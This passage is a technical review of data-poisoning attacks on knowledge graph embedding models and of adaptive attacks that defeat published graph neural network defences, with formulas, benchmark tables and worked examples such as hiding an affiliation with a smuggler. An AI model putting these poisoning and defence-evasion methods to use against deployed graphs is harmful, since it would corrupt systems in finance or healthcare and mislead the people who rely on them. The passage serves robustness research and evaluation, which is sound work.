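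Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, start instead from the vector of one entity in the target fact. To lower the score of (s, r, o), the attacker wants to push s a small step ε in the direction that reduces the score fastest. Every training fact about s also pulls on its vector, so the attacker looks for facts that hold it in place. The benefit of deleting a fact (s, r', o') is estimated as

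$$\eta^{-} = f(s, r', o') - \lambda\, f(s + \varepsilon, r', o')$$

where λ is a constant. The value is high if the fact is plausible now but would be less plausible after the push. For additions the signs are reversed, because the attacker wants facts that become more plausible after the push. The attack makes the changes with the highest values until the budget runs out.

Zhang and colleagues attacked 100 random test facts in each of two benchmarks, FB15k and WN18, which come from the general knowledge base Freebase and the dictionary WordNet. On WN18, one deletion per target lowered the MRR from 0.39 to 0.11 for TransE and from 0.41 to 0.02 for RESCAL, an older relative of DistMult. Random deletions lowered it by at most 0.03. On FB15k, four deletions per target lowered the MRR by only 0.06 or 0.07.

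The paper attributes the difference to the smaller number of facts per entity in WN18. Another likely reason is that some test facts in WN18 follow from an inverse fact in the training data. If the training data includes the fact that a wheel is part of a car, the model can easily infer that a car has a wheel, and deleting that one fact removes the basis for the inference. Researchers have since removed such inverse relations to create WN18RR and FB15k-237, the datasets used to test the 2021 attacks.

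Additions did less damage than deletions, even when the attacker could make more of them. Six adversarial additions per target on WN18 reduced TransE's MRR to 0.21, compared with 0.30 for random additions.

Zhang and colleagues also tried indirect attacks, which change facts about the target entity's neighbours. An operator who checks only the facts about the target entity would miss these changes, but their effect weakens before it reaches the target. On WN18, five indirect deletions per target lowered TransE's MRR from 0.39 to 0.35. Five random deletions raised it to 0.44, so a drop of 0.04 is weak evidence that the attack works.

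### Estimating the effect of one fact

Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019), in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, estimate how much one edit would change the target's score after retraining. Their method, CRIAGE, considers only facts (s', r', o) that have the same object as the target, and assumes that only the object's vector changes. For DistMult, let z be the entry-by-entry product of s and r, and z' the product of s' and r', both written as row vectors. Adding the fact changes the target's score by approximately

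$$\Delta \approx (1-\varphi)\; z\,\big(H + \varphi(1-\varphi)\, z'^{\top} z'\big)^{-1} z'^{\top}$$

Here φ is the probability that the model already assigns to the added fact, and H contains the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the object's vector. Adding a fact that the model already rates as highly probable has little effect, because 1 − φ is close to zero. Removing a fact has approximately the opposite effect of adding it.

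On two small graphs, the rankings of candidate edits from this estimate and from actually retraining the model had correlations between 0.94 and 0.99. Influence functions, a standard method that takes all the model's parameters into account, reached 0.99 but ran out of memory on all but very small graphs.

Finding additions is harder because one target in the YAGO3-10 graph can have 4.5 million candidate additions. CRIAGE uses gradient steps to search for the best vector z', then uses a neural network to translate it back into a subject and a relation.

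With one false fact per target, the strongest version of the attack lowered DistMult's Hits@1 on the YAGO3-10 test set from 37.0% to 26.9%, while random false facts lowered it to 34.9%. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also attacked 100 facts that the model predicted correctly but with the smallest margins. Hits@1 on these fell from 100% to 49.3%, compared with 87.6% for random false facts. The "50.7%" in the paper's introduction is the drop on these 100 facts, so it doesn't measure the attack's effect on typical predictions.

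Raising the score of the second-ranked false fact reduced Hits@1 more than lowering the score of the true fact did, for both models and both benchmarks. True facts usually have other facts in the graph to support them, but a false fact has none, so adding one fact can change its score considerably.

CRIAGE can also help an operator find errors. In one test, a random false fact was planted next to each of 100 true ones. The neighbour that CRIAGE rated as supporting the true fact least was the false one in 42% or 55% of cases, depending on the type of error, compared with about 20% for a random guess. The test assumed that each true fact had exactly one false neighbour, and an attacker would not choose false facts at random.

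### Deleting the most influential facts

In *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) choose which training facts to delete using attribution methods, which were developed to explain predictions. These methods estimate which training examples a prediction depends on. The attacker considers all training facts that share an entity with the target and deletes the one with the greatest influence.

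The simplest methods compare the facts' vectors. DistMult's score is a sum of products, and the products before summation form a vector for the whole fact. For (Mara, works with, Ivo), this vector is (2, 1). The attacker deletes the candidate whose vector is most similar to the target's, for instance by cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the vectors. Gradient methods instead compare how the two facts would change the model's parameters during training. Influence functions also account for the curvature of the loss:

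$$\phi(t, x) = \big\langle g(t),\; H^{-1} g(x) \big\rangle$$

where g(t) and g(x) are the gradients of the loss for the target t and the training fact x, and H now covers all the model's parameters.

The experiments covered DistMult, TransE, ComplEx (a version of DistMult that uses complex numbers) and ConvE, which combines the subject and relation in a convolutional network. The datasets were WN18RR, with 86,835 training facts, and FB15k-237, with 272,115. For each model and dataset, the targets were 100 test facts drawn from those the model ranked first, so the MRR before the attack was 1.00. TransE ranked only 15 test facts first on WN18RR, so its results there are less reliable. The attacker knew the model and its vectors and made one edit per target.

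The table gives the MRR after retraining without the deleted facts. "Random" means a random fact that shares an entity with the target, and "best earlier" is the strongest of the older attacks that ran successfully.

| Dataset | Model | Random | Best earlier | Cosine | Gradient cosine | Influence function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
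| WN18RR | ComplEx | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| WN18RR | TransE | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

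On WN18RR, the cosine attack deleted about 0.1% of the training facts, and only 16% of DistMult's target predictions stayed in first place. The others had a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.11, which corresponds to roughly ninth place.

The abstract states that the attacks improve the degradation in MRR "by up to 62% over the baselines", but the paper doesn't say which two figures this compares. It is probably the difference of 62 percentage points for DistMult on WN18RR, where the best attack lowered the MRR by 75% and random deletions of neighbouring facts lowered it by 13%. However, the same calculation for ConvE gives 65 points, since another gradient method lowered its MRR by 83% and random deletions lowered it by 18%. The largest advantage over the best earlier attack was 58 points, for ComplEx on WN18RR.

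Most of the large drops on FB15k-237 were probably not caused by the attack. Deleting 100 random facts from anywhere in the graph reduced DistMult's MRR from 1.00 to 0.68, but losing so few of the 272,115 facts is very unlikely to do that much damage. More likely, the targets were facts that one trained model had ranked first, and a newly trained model ranks some of them lower even without an attack. If so, the cosine attack lowered DistMult's MRR from about 0.68 to 0.56, and the reported drop of 44% greatly overstates its effect. On WN18RR, deleting random facts from anywhere in the graph left the MRR between 0.93 and 0.99, so most of the damage there does come from the attack.

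Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the number of facts neighbouring each target. Targets in FB15k-237 have many more, so the model can still rely on the others after losing one.

The attribution methods were less useful for additions. The attacker copies the most influential fact, replaces the entity that is not in the target with the most dissimilar one, and adds the altered copy to the graph. On WN18RR, this lowered the MRR by 11% to 14% for DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE, while random additions lowered it by 3% at most. For TransE, no attribution method beat random additions near the target. On FB15k-237, the best method lowered the MRR by only 0.02 to 0.04 more than the best random additions did.

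### Adding facts that fit a pattern

In *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) designed a different attack for adding facts to the graph. It promotes a false fact, called a decoy, above the true one in the model's ranking. The added facts must lead the model to infer the decoy, because the ranking ignores facts already in the graph, so adding the decoy itself would not work.

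Suppose Ivo is a known smuggler and Mara wants to hide that she works with him. In the example above, DistMult ranks Ivo first with a score of 3 and Lena last with 1.5. Mara adds the fact (Lena, works with, Mara). DistMult gives a fact and its reverse the same score because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, so when training raises the score of the added fact, it also raises the score of (Mara, works with, Lena).

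Training pushes Lena's vector in the direction (1, 1), which is the product of Mara's vector and the relation's vector. If Lena's vector moves from (0.5, 1) to (1.5, 2), her score rises to 3.5 and Ivo drops to second place, although no fact about Ivo has changed. Retraining also moves Mara's vector, which raises Ivo's score. But if the relation's vector stays fixed and Lena's and Mara's vectors take equally small gradient steps, Lena's score rises twice as fast as Ivo's.

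This attack exploits symmetry, the pattern in which a relation holds in both directions. The paper also tests two other patterns:

- Inversion uses a second relation that means the reverse of the first, as "employs" is the reverse of "works for". The attacker looks for a relation whose vector cancels the target relation's. In DistMult their entry-by-entry product should be close to 1, and in TransE their sum should be close to 0.
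- Composition uses two facts that together imply the decoy. If Mara rents an office from a firm and the firm employs Lena, the model may infer that Mara works with Lena. The attacker looks for two relations whose vectors combine to approximate the target relation's, by multiplication in DistMult and by addition in TransE.

The attacker must also choose the decoy entity. One option is the entity ranked just below the correct one, Tom in the example. Another is the entity whose vector is least similar to the correct one's, Lena in the example. The option that takes the most computation is to calculate from the model's scores how strongly each candidate violates the pattern.

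For each target, the attacker chose one decoy for the subject and one for the object. The symmetry and inversion attacks therefore added up to two facts per target, and the composition attack added up to four. The targets were all the test facts that the clean model ranked in the top ten. There were between 1,195 and 1,369 of these on WN18RR and between 3,342 and 5,359 on FB15k-237. For DistMult on WN18RR, the symmetry attack could add up to 2,630 facts, or 3% of the training set. The table gives the MRR for the most damaging version of each attack.

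| Dataset | Model | Clean graph | Best earlier | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| WN18RR | ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| WN18RR | TransE | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
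| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Symmetry was the most effective attack pattern for every model on both datasets, lowering MRR by about a third on WN18RR and by 16% to 25% on FB15k-237. The paper says its attacks outperform earlier ones in all cases, but in two of the eight rows the results are equal to two decimal places.

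Inversion had little effect, probably because both benchmarks had their inverse relations removed. On the older WN18, which still has them, inversion was the strongest attack against ComplEx and lowered the MRR from 0.99 to 0.84. A test on a graph without inverse relations can therefore overstate how robust a model would be on a graph that has them.

The composition attack even improved TransE's score on WN18RR, from 0.36 to 0.53. The decoys rose in the ranking as intended, but so did the targets. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that WN18RR has no composition patterns of its own, and that adding some helped TransE predict facts in general.

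These figures are not directly comparable with those for additions in the attribution paper, which used one edit per target and only targets ranked first. The symmetry attack also added thousands of facts at once, and they may have reinforced one another. A money launderer with a single affiliation to hide would add only two facts, and the experiment doesn't measure how well two would work on their own.

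### Cheap attacks and high-stakes use

Bhardwaj concludes that simple attacks match or outperform those that need more computation. For DistMult on WN18RR, the cosine method took 0.07 seconds to choose deletions for 100 targets, while influence functions took 79 minutes and did slightly less damage. Among the pattern attacks on WN18, the slowest composition attack took 46 minutes and lowered DistMult's MRR from 0.82 to 0.79, while a symmetry attack took 23 seconds and lowered it to 0.50.

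The main exception is ConvE on WN18RR, where deletions chosen by cosine similarity did no more damage than random ones. ConvE computes its vectors for whole facts with a deeper network, and their similarity seems to predict influence less well. Comparing gradients still worked, and takes seconds rather than hours. Developers therefore have little reason to skip such a test to save time, but they should run more than one method.

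The thesis argues that good predictive performance is not enough to justify using these models where errors affect people's lives, as in healthcare or finance. High stakes give adversaries a motive, and they often have the opportunity too, because many knowledge graphs are compiled automatically from the Web or from users' contributions. The experiments support the argument in that models with high scores on ordinary test facts lost many of those predictions after one or two edits per target, but they don't show how often a deployed system would fail. The graphs came from WordNet and Freebase, and the attacker could read the model's vectors. An outsider would have to train a surrogate model, and neither of the 2021 papers tests whether the attacks transfer to a different model.

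Deletion tests are useful even if no outsider can delete facts, because a prediction that disappears when one fact is deleted may also be lost if someone forgets to enter that fact. An operator could report how many important predictions depend on a single fact and have a person check those facts.

The experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and concern models that use embeddings to rank facts. Their figures can't be applied to systems that retrieve facts from a knowledge graph and give them to a language model as text. In those systems, a false fact could affect the next answer without any retraining, so evasion becomes possible again. But the language model might ignore the false fact if it contradicts what the model learned in training. If an embedding model selects the facts to retrieve, the older attacks could still disrupt that step, but a drop in MRR would not measure how many final answers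 become wrong. Testing such a system would require editing the graph and counting the wrong answers before and after retraining the embedding model.

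## Re-testing published defences with attacks built for them

Researchers have published dozens of defences against attacks on graph neural networks, usually with a table showing that the defended model keeps far more of its accuracy than a GCN. Virtually all of these tables come from attacks that ignore the defence. Most often, the researchers ran Nettack or Metattack against a simplified GCN and tested the defended model on the altered graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 defences from major conferences and journals and re-tested seven with adaptive attacks.

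### What the defences change

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted the 49 defences by the part of the system each one changes. Before running any experiments, they picked at least one defence from nearly every group, usually the most cited.

Three of the seven defences change the graph. Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes whose features have too little in common. If the nodes are papers, it divides the number of words that appear in both by the number that appear in either, and deletes the edge if the result doesn't exceed a threshold. SVD-GCN keeps only the strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix, because Nettack's changes tend to affect the weak ones. ProGNN learns a new adjacency matrix together with the model's weights. Its training loss is lower when the matrix stays close to the original, has few edges and strong patterns, and connects nodes with similar features.

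GRAND changes the training by blanking out the features of random nodes, spreading the remaining features along the edges, and optimizing the model to give the same answer for several such random versions of the input. Adversarial training, which is not among the seven defences, trains the model on newly attacked graphs in every round.

The other three change the architecture:

- GNNGuard compares the vectors of connected nodes in each layer, gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, and ignores the most dissimilar pairs.
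- RGCN represents each node by a probability distribution instead of a fixed vector, and gives less weight to features with a high variance.
- Soft-Median-GDC first links each node to the 64 nodes most relevant to it, then replaces the mean over neighbours with an approximate median.

Several of these defences were designed around a property of the edges that one attack, often Nettack, adds to a graph. Filtering for that property stops that attack, but an attacker who knows the filter can choose edges that pass it. In the tuned version of Jaccard-GCN, for example, the threshold was zero, so a false citation passed if the two papers shared at least one word. Mujkanovic and colleagues had a working attack after about half an hour. Its added edges joined papers of different classes about as often as those added in attacks on a plain GCN, so the filter had done little to keep such edges out.

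### Six steps to an adaptive attack

The procedure of Mujkanovic and colleagues starts with cheap tests and moves on to more expensive ones:

1. **Find out how the defence works.** A filter on the graph, an extra term in the training loss and a new way of combining neighbours each call for a different attack.
2. **Look for obvious weaknesses.** Try altered graphs from attacks on similar models, or a search without gradients, such as greedy brute force.
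3. **Run a gradient attack on the defended model itself.** FGA needs only one gradient per attempt, so it suits early trials. PGD is stronger. For poisoning, use Metattack or Meta-PGD.
4. **Repair the gradients.** Replace or switch off any component that has no useful gradient while searching for edges, then restore it before measuring accuracy.
5. **Choose a loss that rises only if the attack gets stronger.** Cross-entropy fails this test, while the tanh margin usually works for global attacks.
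6. **Tune the attack.** The step size, the number of steps and the optimiser can decide whether an attack looks weak or strong.

The fourth step usually took the most ingenuity. GNNGuard divides by numbers that can be close to zero, so the attackers raised a small safety constant from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² during the search. Soft-Median-GDC measures how far each neighbour is from the median. Absent edges have no neighbour to measure and therefore no gradient, so the attackers computed the distance to every node instead.

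These shortcuts can't make an attack look stronger than it is, because the final test always uses the complete defence. If the simplified model approximates the defence poorly, the search finds edges that do little harm to the real model, and the measured accuracy is too high. The result is therefore still a valid upper bound on adversarial accuracy.

Some defences had to be attacked with several techniques at once. Against ProGNN, the researchers varied the random seed, dropped a computationally demanding term from the training loss, restarted the search from random points and began Meta-PGD with a perturbed graph that already worked against a GCN. GRAND resisted Meta-PGD until they started from a perturbed graph that worked against ProGNN. Without that last attempt, GRAND would have appeared considerably more robust than it is.

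### The failure of SVD-GCN

SVD-GCN can look strong because the attacks used against it barely change the graph its GCN receives. The method treats the adjacency matrix A as a sum of patterns and keeps only the r strongest. A false edge between two little-known papers hardly affects those patterns, so most of the edge is removed before the graph reaches the GCN. Nettack has little effect because it adds such edges. PGD and FGA could in principle take the approximation into account, but the strongest patterns respond so erratically to small changes in A that the gradients are of little use.

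Mujkanovic and colleagues took about three days to find a way around this. They separated the altered graph into the original matrix A and the attacker's changes δA, and replaced the approximation, written LRA, with

$$\mathrm{LRA}(A + \delta A) \;\approx\; \mathrm{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W, \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{P_{ii} + P_{jj}}{2}, \qquad P = \sum_{k=1}^{r} v_k v_k^{\top}$$

where v_k is the k-th strongest pattern, written as a vector with one entry per node, and ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The number P_jj lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of a change at node j survives the approximation. The weight W_ij is the average for the two ends of an edge. If P_ii is 0.9 and P_jj is 0.7, about 80% of a new edge between i and j gets through. If the values are 0.05 and 0.03, only 4% does.

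The values P_jj always add up to r, the number of patterns. With 50 patterns and 2,485 nodes, their average is 0.02, and a randomly chosen false edge loses about 98% of its weight. This explains why ordinary attacks looked harmless. But the strongest patterns have large entries at only a few nodes, and edges between those nodes keep almost all of their weight.

The stand-in has a stable gradient because its first term doesn't depend on the attacker's changes and its second is a simple product. It relies on the strongest patterns keeping roughly the same direction after the attack, which the researchers found they did. The researchers added the same weights to Nettack and greedy brute force so that these attacks, too, would avoid edges that the defence removes.

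The new attacks mostly linked well-connected, central nodes. On Cora ML, they reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24% with a budget of 2% of the edges, or about 101 flips. In the global tests with slightly larger budgets, its accuracy fell as low as 9%, worse than random guessing among the seven classes and far worse than an undefended GCN.

The SVD-GCN paper had already tested an adaptive attack, which combined Nettack's changes with the strongest patterns of the clean graph. The resulting matrix was full of fractional edges that no real attacker could create, yet the attack still did less damage than the one built for the re-test. An attack described as "adaptive" takes the defence into account, but it can still be weak.

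The idea behind the defence was also doubtful. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that effective attacks on a plain GCN can change the strong patterns too, so removing the weak ones doesn't reliably remove the attack.

### Results for all seven

The main experiments used Cora ML, in a version with 2,485 papers and 5,069 citations, and Citeseer, with 2,110 papers and 3,668 citations. On each of five random data splits, the researchers tested evasion and poisoning, both as global attacks and as attacks on single nodes. For the single-node attacks, they targeted 120 nodes per split, 20 from each of six degree ranges.

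Many defences did poorly with their published settings. To avoid dismissing them unfairly, Mujkanovic and colleagues searched for settings that made each one more robust to the adaptive attacks without reducing its clean accuracy. They tuned the GCN in the same way. Most of the tuned models improved in both robustness and clean accuracy, though GNNGuard hardly improved.

The adaptive attacks lowered robustness scores by 40% on average compared with attacks transferred from a GCN, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The scores were RAUC for global attacks and the area under the whole accuracy curve for attacks on single targets. The paper concludes that earlier estimates were roughly 40% too optimistic, but the overestimate is larger as a percentage of the new scores. For example, a score that falls from 1.0 to 0.6 was 67% too high.

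Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN under global attacks, and most of the others were about as robust as the GCN. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept part of their advantage in some settings. GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora ML. Models with higher clean accuracy also tended to be more robust, so a trade-off between the two does not explain the weak results.

All of these figures are upper bounds, but the bound for the GCN is probably tighter. Researchers had spent years developing attacks for GCNs, whereas each defence was facing its first serious attack. Future attacks are therefore more likely to lower the defences' scores than the GCN's. The comparison favours the defences, which strengthens the conclusion that they added little.

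The two citation networks provide narrower evidence. Most of the defences were too slow for larger graphs, so Mujkanovic and colleagues built a defence similar to Jaccard-GCN for the arXiv network. It deletes edges between papers with a low cosine similarity. It was somewhat more accurate than a GCN under a transferred attack, but slightly less accurate under an adaptive one. The test used a single random seed, so the small difference under the adaptive attack may be due to chance, but the defence clearly no longer had an advantage there.

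### A minimum test for new defences

Mujkanovic and colleagues published the altered graphs from their attacks so that others can test new defences on them. A claim that a model is more robust than a GCN is false if the model's accuracy on any of these graphs is no higher than the GCN's worst accuracy at the same budget. Developers can check this without designing an attack.

Passing proves much less, because each graph was built to exploit the weaknesses of a particular model. When the researchers applied every attack to every other model, the attack designed for a model damaged it most in 15 of 16 cases. SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had not contained the graphs made for it, even though 101 flips are enough to ruin it. Attacks on SVD-GCN link important nodes, while those on GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC delete an unusually large share of edges, so no single altered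 graph is likely to defeat all the models.

A developer who adjusts a model until it passes a public collection of tests has fitted it to those tests, so passing is little evidence that the model will withstand other attacks. The graphs in the collection are also versions of Cora ML and Citeseer, so a bank would have to attack several models on its own payment network to get a comparable set. ProGNN would be a good source of attacks, since those made against it transferred particularly well to other models.

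### Adversarial training and memorised graphs

Mujkanovic and colleagues left out adversarial training for three reasons. If the training graph is already poisoned, the method may teach the model to keep giving the poisoned answers. An adaptive poisoning attack would also have to differentiate through all the attacks made during training, which takes a great deal of computation. Finally, they suspected that the gains in earlier papers came from something other than adversarial training. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) confirmed this suspicion, at least for evasion attacks.

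Adversarial training looks for weights θ that work well on the worst permitted graph:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\hat{G} \in \Phi(G)} \; \sum_{i} \ell\big(f_\theta(\hat{G})_i,\, y_i\big)$$

where the sum covers the labelled training nodes. In practice, each round attacks the current model for a few steps and then adjusts the weights on the altered graph. Earlier work usually combined this with self-training. A first model guesses the labels of all unlabelled nodes, and the final model trains on those guesses as if they were correct.

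Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier studies, all transductive, and prove that this setting has a trivial solution. A defender can store the clean graph, including the test nodes, alongside any model and use it in place of any altered graph that someone submits. The model's predictions never change, so its accuracy under attack equals its clean accuracy. If the model has the lowest possible clean error, this arrangement is also an optimal solution to the adversarial training problem. But the model has learned nothing about attacks, and the arrangement can't classify nodes added later, such as new accounts.

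Self-training lets an ordinary model do something similar. The guessed labels come from the clean graph and cover the test nodes, so a model can learn to match each guess to a set of features and ignore the edges, as an MLP does. Gosch and colleagues trained a flexible model called GPRGNN this way on Cora and attacked it with PGD. With a budget equal to the number of edges in the graph, the attack reduced accuracy only from 82.0% to 81.7%. The lowest accuracy under any of the four attacks was 80.6%.

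They also trained a GCN on Cora with and without self-training, and with and without adversarial training. Most of the gain in robustness came from self-training. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could make the GCN less robust. The earlier papers had credited adversarial training with an improvement that mostly came from leaked information about the test nodes.

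### An attack with a limit at each node

Gosch and colleagues found a second problem in the attacks used for training. A global budget of 5% allows hundreds of changes on Cora ML, where most nodes have fewer than three edges. The attacker can therefore replace whole neighbourhoods. Many of the nodes whose predictions PR-BCD flipped had more changes than original edges, so their correct class may have changed too.

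This affects what a model learns. GPRGNN first applies an MLP to each node's features to get a matrix H and then computes

$$\sum_{k=0}^{10} \gamma_k\, \hat{A}^k H$$

where Â is the normalised adjacency matrix of a GCN. The term for k = 0 contains the node's own features, k = 1 adds its neighbours, and so on. A GCN has fixed weights for these terms, but GPRGNN learns the weights γ_k. When the training attacks could rewire whole neighbourhoods, it learned to pay almost no attention to the edges. That makes a model robust, but it defeats the purpose of using a graph.

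The proposed remedy, locally constrained randomised block coordinate descent (LR-BCD), adds a budget for each node to PR-BCD. In most of the experiments, a node's budget was half its number of edges, rounded down. After each gradient step, the attack sorts the candidate flips by their estimated value and accepts them in that order if the global budget and both nodes' budgets allow it. For example, if P has two edges, it can take part in one flip. If the best candidates are P–S and P–T, the attack accepts P–S, skips P–T, and moves on to flips that don't involve P.

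Rounding gives a node with one edge a budget of zero, so the attack can neither delete that edge nor add another. It can still change the node's prediction by altering edges further away. This restriction excludes many unrealistic changes, but it also rules out adding a second payment to an account that has only one, which a fraudster could easily do. Accuracy under LR-BCD is therefore not a safe estimate for a system where the main risk is new accounts with few connections.

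LR-BCD works on blocks, so it uses little enough time and memory to run during training. On the arXiv dataset, each round took about ten seconds and less than 20 GB of memory, while the older method would have needed several terabytes.

### Adversarial training on unseen nodes

In the inductive experiments, the training graph contained no validation or test nodes. The researchers labelled 20 nodes per class and used 10% of all nodes for testing. Self-training was now legitimate because the guessed labels no longer covered the test nodes. The table gives percentage accuracy on Citeseer, averaged over three splits, with an attack budget of 25% of the edges that touch the attacked nodes. All accuracies under attack come from attacks on the model itself.

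| Model | Training | Clean | LR-BCD | PR-BCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | ordinary | 72.0 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| GCN | self-training | 73.1 | 54.5 | 45.5 |
| GCN | self-training and LR-BCD | 71.8 | 56.2 | 46.1 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | ordinary | 72.9 | 61.5 | 52.6 |
| GPRGNN | ordinary | 74.2 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| GPRGNN | self-training | 73.7 | 63.7 | 57.6 |
| GPRGNN | self-training and LR-BCD | 73.7 | 70.1 | 60.9 |
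| GPRGNN | self-training and PR-BCD | 72.6 | 68.5 | 64.3 |

The best GPRGNN lost less than four points under LR-BCD, while the ordinary GCN lost almost 27. Gosch and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is an effective defence if the model is flexible enough, but their table only partly supports this. Under LR-BCD, the best GPRGNN beat the GCN by 24.8 points, of which 5.5 came from the architecture, 12.9 from self-training and 6.4 from adversarial training. For the GCN, adversarial training added less than two points beyond self-training, a difference within the margin of error.

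The comparison with Soft-Median-GDC also needs care, because that model was trained without self-training. Under LR-BCD, a GPRGNN with self-training alone was only about two points better than Soft-Median-GDC, and on Cora ML the two were level. A fair comparison between adversarial training and the Soft Median would give both models the guessed labels.

The combined method improved robustness on different kinds of networks. At the same budget, LR-BCD reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora ML from 82.5% to 48.5%, but reduced the adversarially trained GPRGNN's only from 83.3% to 74.4%. On WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, the GCN fell from 74.6% to 35.4% and the GPRGNN from 73.3% to 62.8%. On the heterophilic network Squirrel, the GPRGNN was less accurate than the GCN on clean data (37.8% against 42.0%) but more accurate under attack (33.8% against 15.8%).

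Robustness was partly specific to the attack used in training. The GPRGNN trained with LR-BCD did better against LR-BCD, and the one trained with PR-BCD did better against PR-BCD. Since these two attacks are closely related, a different kind of search, such as the evolutionary one in *EvA*, may lower accuracy further. The 70.1% in the table is therefore best read as accuracy against a known family of attacks.

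### Newer defences

*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2023) begins with another adaptive re-test, which attacked single nodes of Cora ML and Citeseer after training. Of the robust models tested, only the Soft Median, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN were clearly better than a GCN. Their curves were nearly identical, and all three fell below an MLP as the attack budget grew. The Soft Median is the only one of the original seven defences that kept an advantage in both this test and the one by Mujkanovic and colleagues.

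Hou and colleagues explain the similarity by showing that the three models solve nearly the same problem. Each computes node vectors that are close to both the original features and the vectors of neighbouring nodes. The models penalise the distance y between two connected nodes, and the penalty's slope determines how strongly the edge pulls them together. In a GCN, the penalty is y², so the pull is 2y and a very different neighbour has the greatest influence. In the three more robust models, the penalty is roughly y, so every edge has about the same pull. This limits the influence of one extreme neighbour, but the total pull of false edges still grows in proportion to their number.

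Their own model, RUNG, uses a penalty that stops growing:

$$\rho(y) = \begin{cases} y - \dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & \text{if } y < \gamma \\[2mm] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & \text{if } y \ge \gamma \end{cases}$$

The pull is now 1 − y/γ, where y is the distance between two connected nodes, and it is zero once y reaches the threshold γ. If γ is 4, the pull is 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.25 at a distance of 3, and an edge at a distance of 8 has no effect. In a simulation with points scattered around a true centre and a growing share of distant outliers, this estimate stayed close to the centre while the others moved towards the outliers.

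Hou and colleagues report that RUNG is significantly more robust than earlier models and keeps its clean accuracy. Extreme neighbours are useless for attacking RUNG, but neighbours from another class that are closer than the threshold γ still have some influence, and an attacker who knows γ could search for them. The threshold also assumes that neighbours are normally similar. Ngo and colleagues found that RUNG became unstable on networks with low homophily, where a genuine edge may look like one added by an attacker.

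*RGDM* (2026) also reports an adaptive test of its method, which produces an augmented graph for another model to train on. The test used a version of Metattack designed with knowledge of the defence, with a budget of 25%. On Citeseer, RGDM combined with a defence called SG-GSR did 3.9% better than SG-GSR alone. The attack altered the augmented graph just before SG-GSR trained on it. A fraudster would have to change the graph before RGDM processes it, and the best changes at that point may be different. The paper limits its claim to the tested attacks at this one budget.

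*GJDNet* (2026) reports strong results under Nettack and under Min-Max, an attack that alternates between changing the graph and retraining the model. Under Nettack on Cora, the accuracy of GCN, RGCN and Jaccard-GCN dropped sharply after more than two flips per target, while GJDNet remained stable. But SVD-GCN also resisted Nettack until the attack was modified to account for which edges would survive. Min-Max is not a strong substitute, since Mujkanovic and colleagues describe alternating optimisation as weaker for poisoning than reusing an evasion attack. More convincing evidence would come from running PGD or Meta-PGD on GJDNet itself, replacing any components that hinder the search while it runs, and from an evolutionary search that needs no gradients.

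## Comparisons of many models under one protocol

The published tests of GJDNet and RGDM don't show which is more robust, because they used different attacks, budgets and baselines. A shared protocol fixes these choices for every model, along with the data splits and the amount of tuning, so differences between scores are more likely to come from the models. Researchers can also change one choice at a time and see how much it affects the results.

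The Graph Robustness Benchmark, released in 2021, was an early protocol of this kind. According to Ngo and colleagues, it mainly covers global evasion attacks and leaves out attacks on single nodes, poisoning, and the distinction between homophilic and heterophilic networks. Their own benchmark covers all three.

They also list gaps in the original evaluations of six well-known attacks. The PGD tests used only a GCN, and the data splits for the PGD and Nettack tests are not public. FGA has no public evaluation code. The tests of GOttack, a recent attack that chooses edges by the structural roles of the nodes, used models with fixed settings. In several cases, it is unclear whether anyone tuned the models under attack.

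### The protocol

Ngo and colleagues used the three citation networks and two Wikipedia networks mentioned earlier, plus the arXiv citation network. They trained each model on 10% of the nodes, tuned it on another 10% and took the targets from the remaining 80%. The attacks were grey-box and could change between one and five edges per target. The researchers used each altered graph to test both evasion and poisoning.

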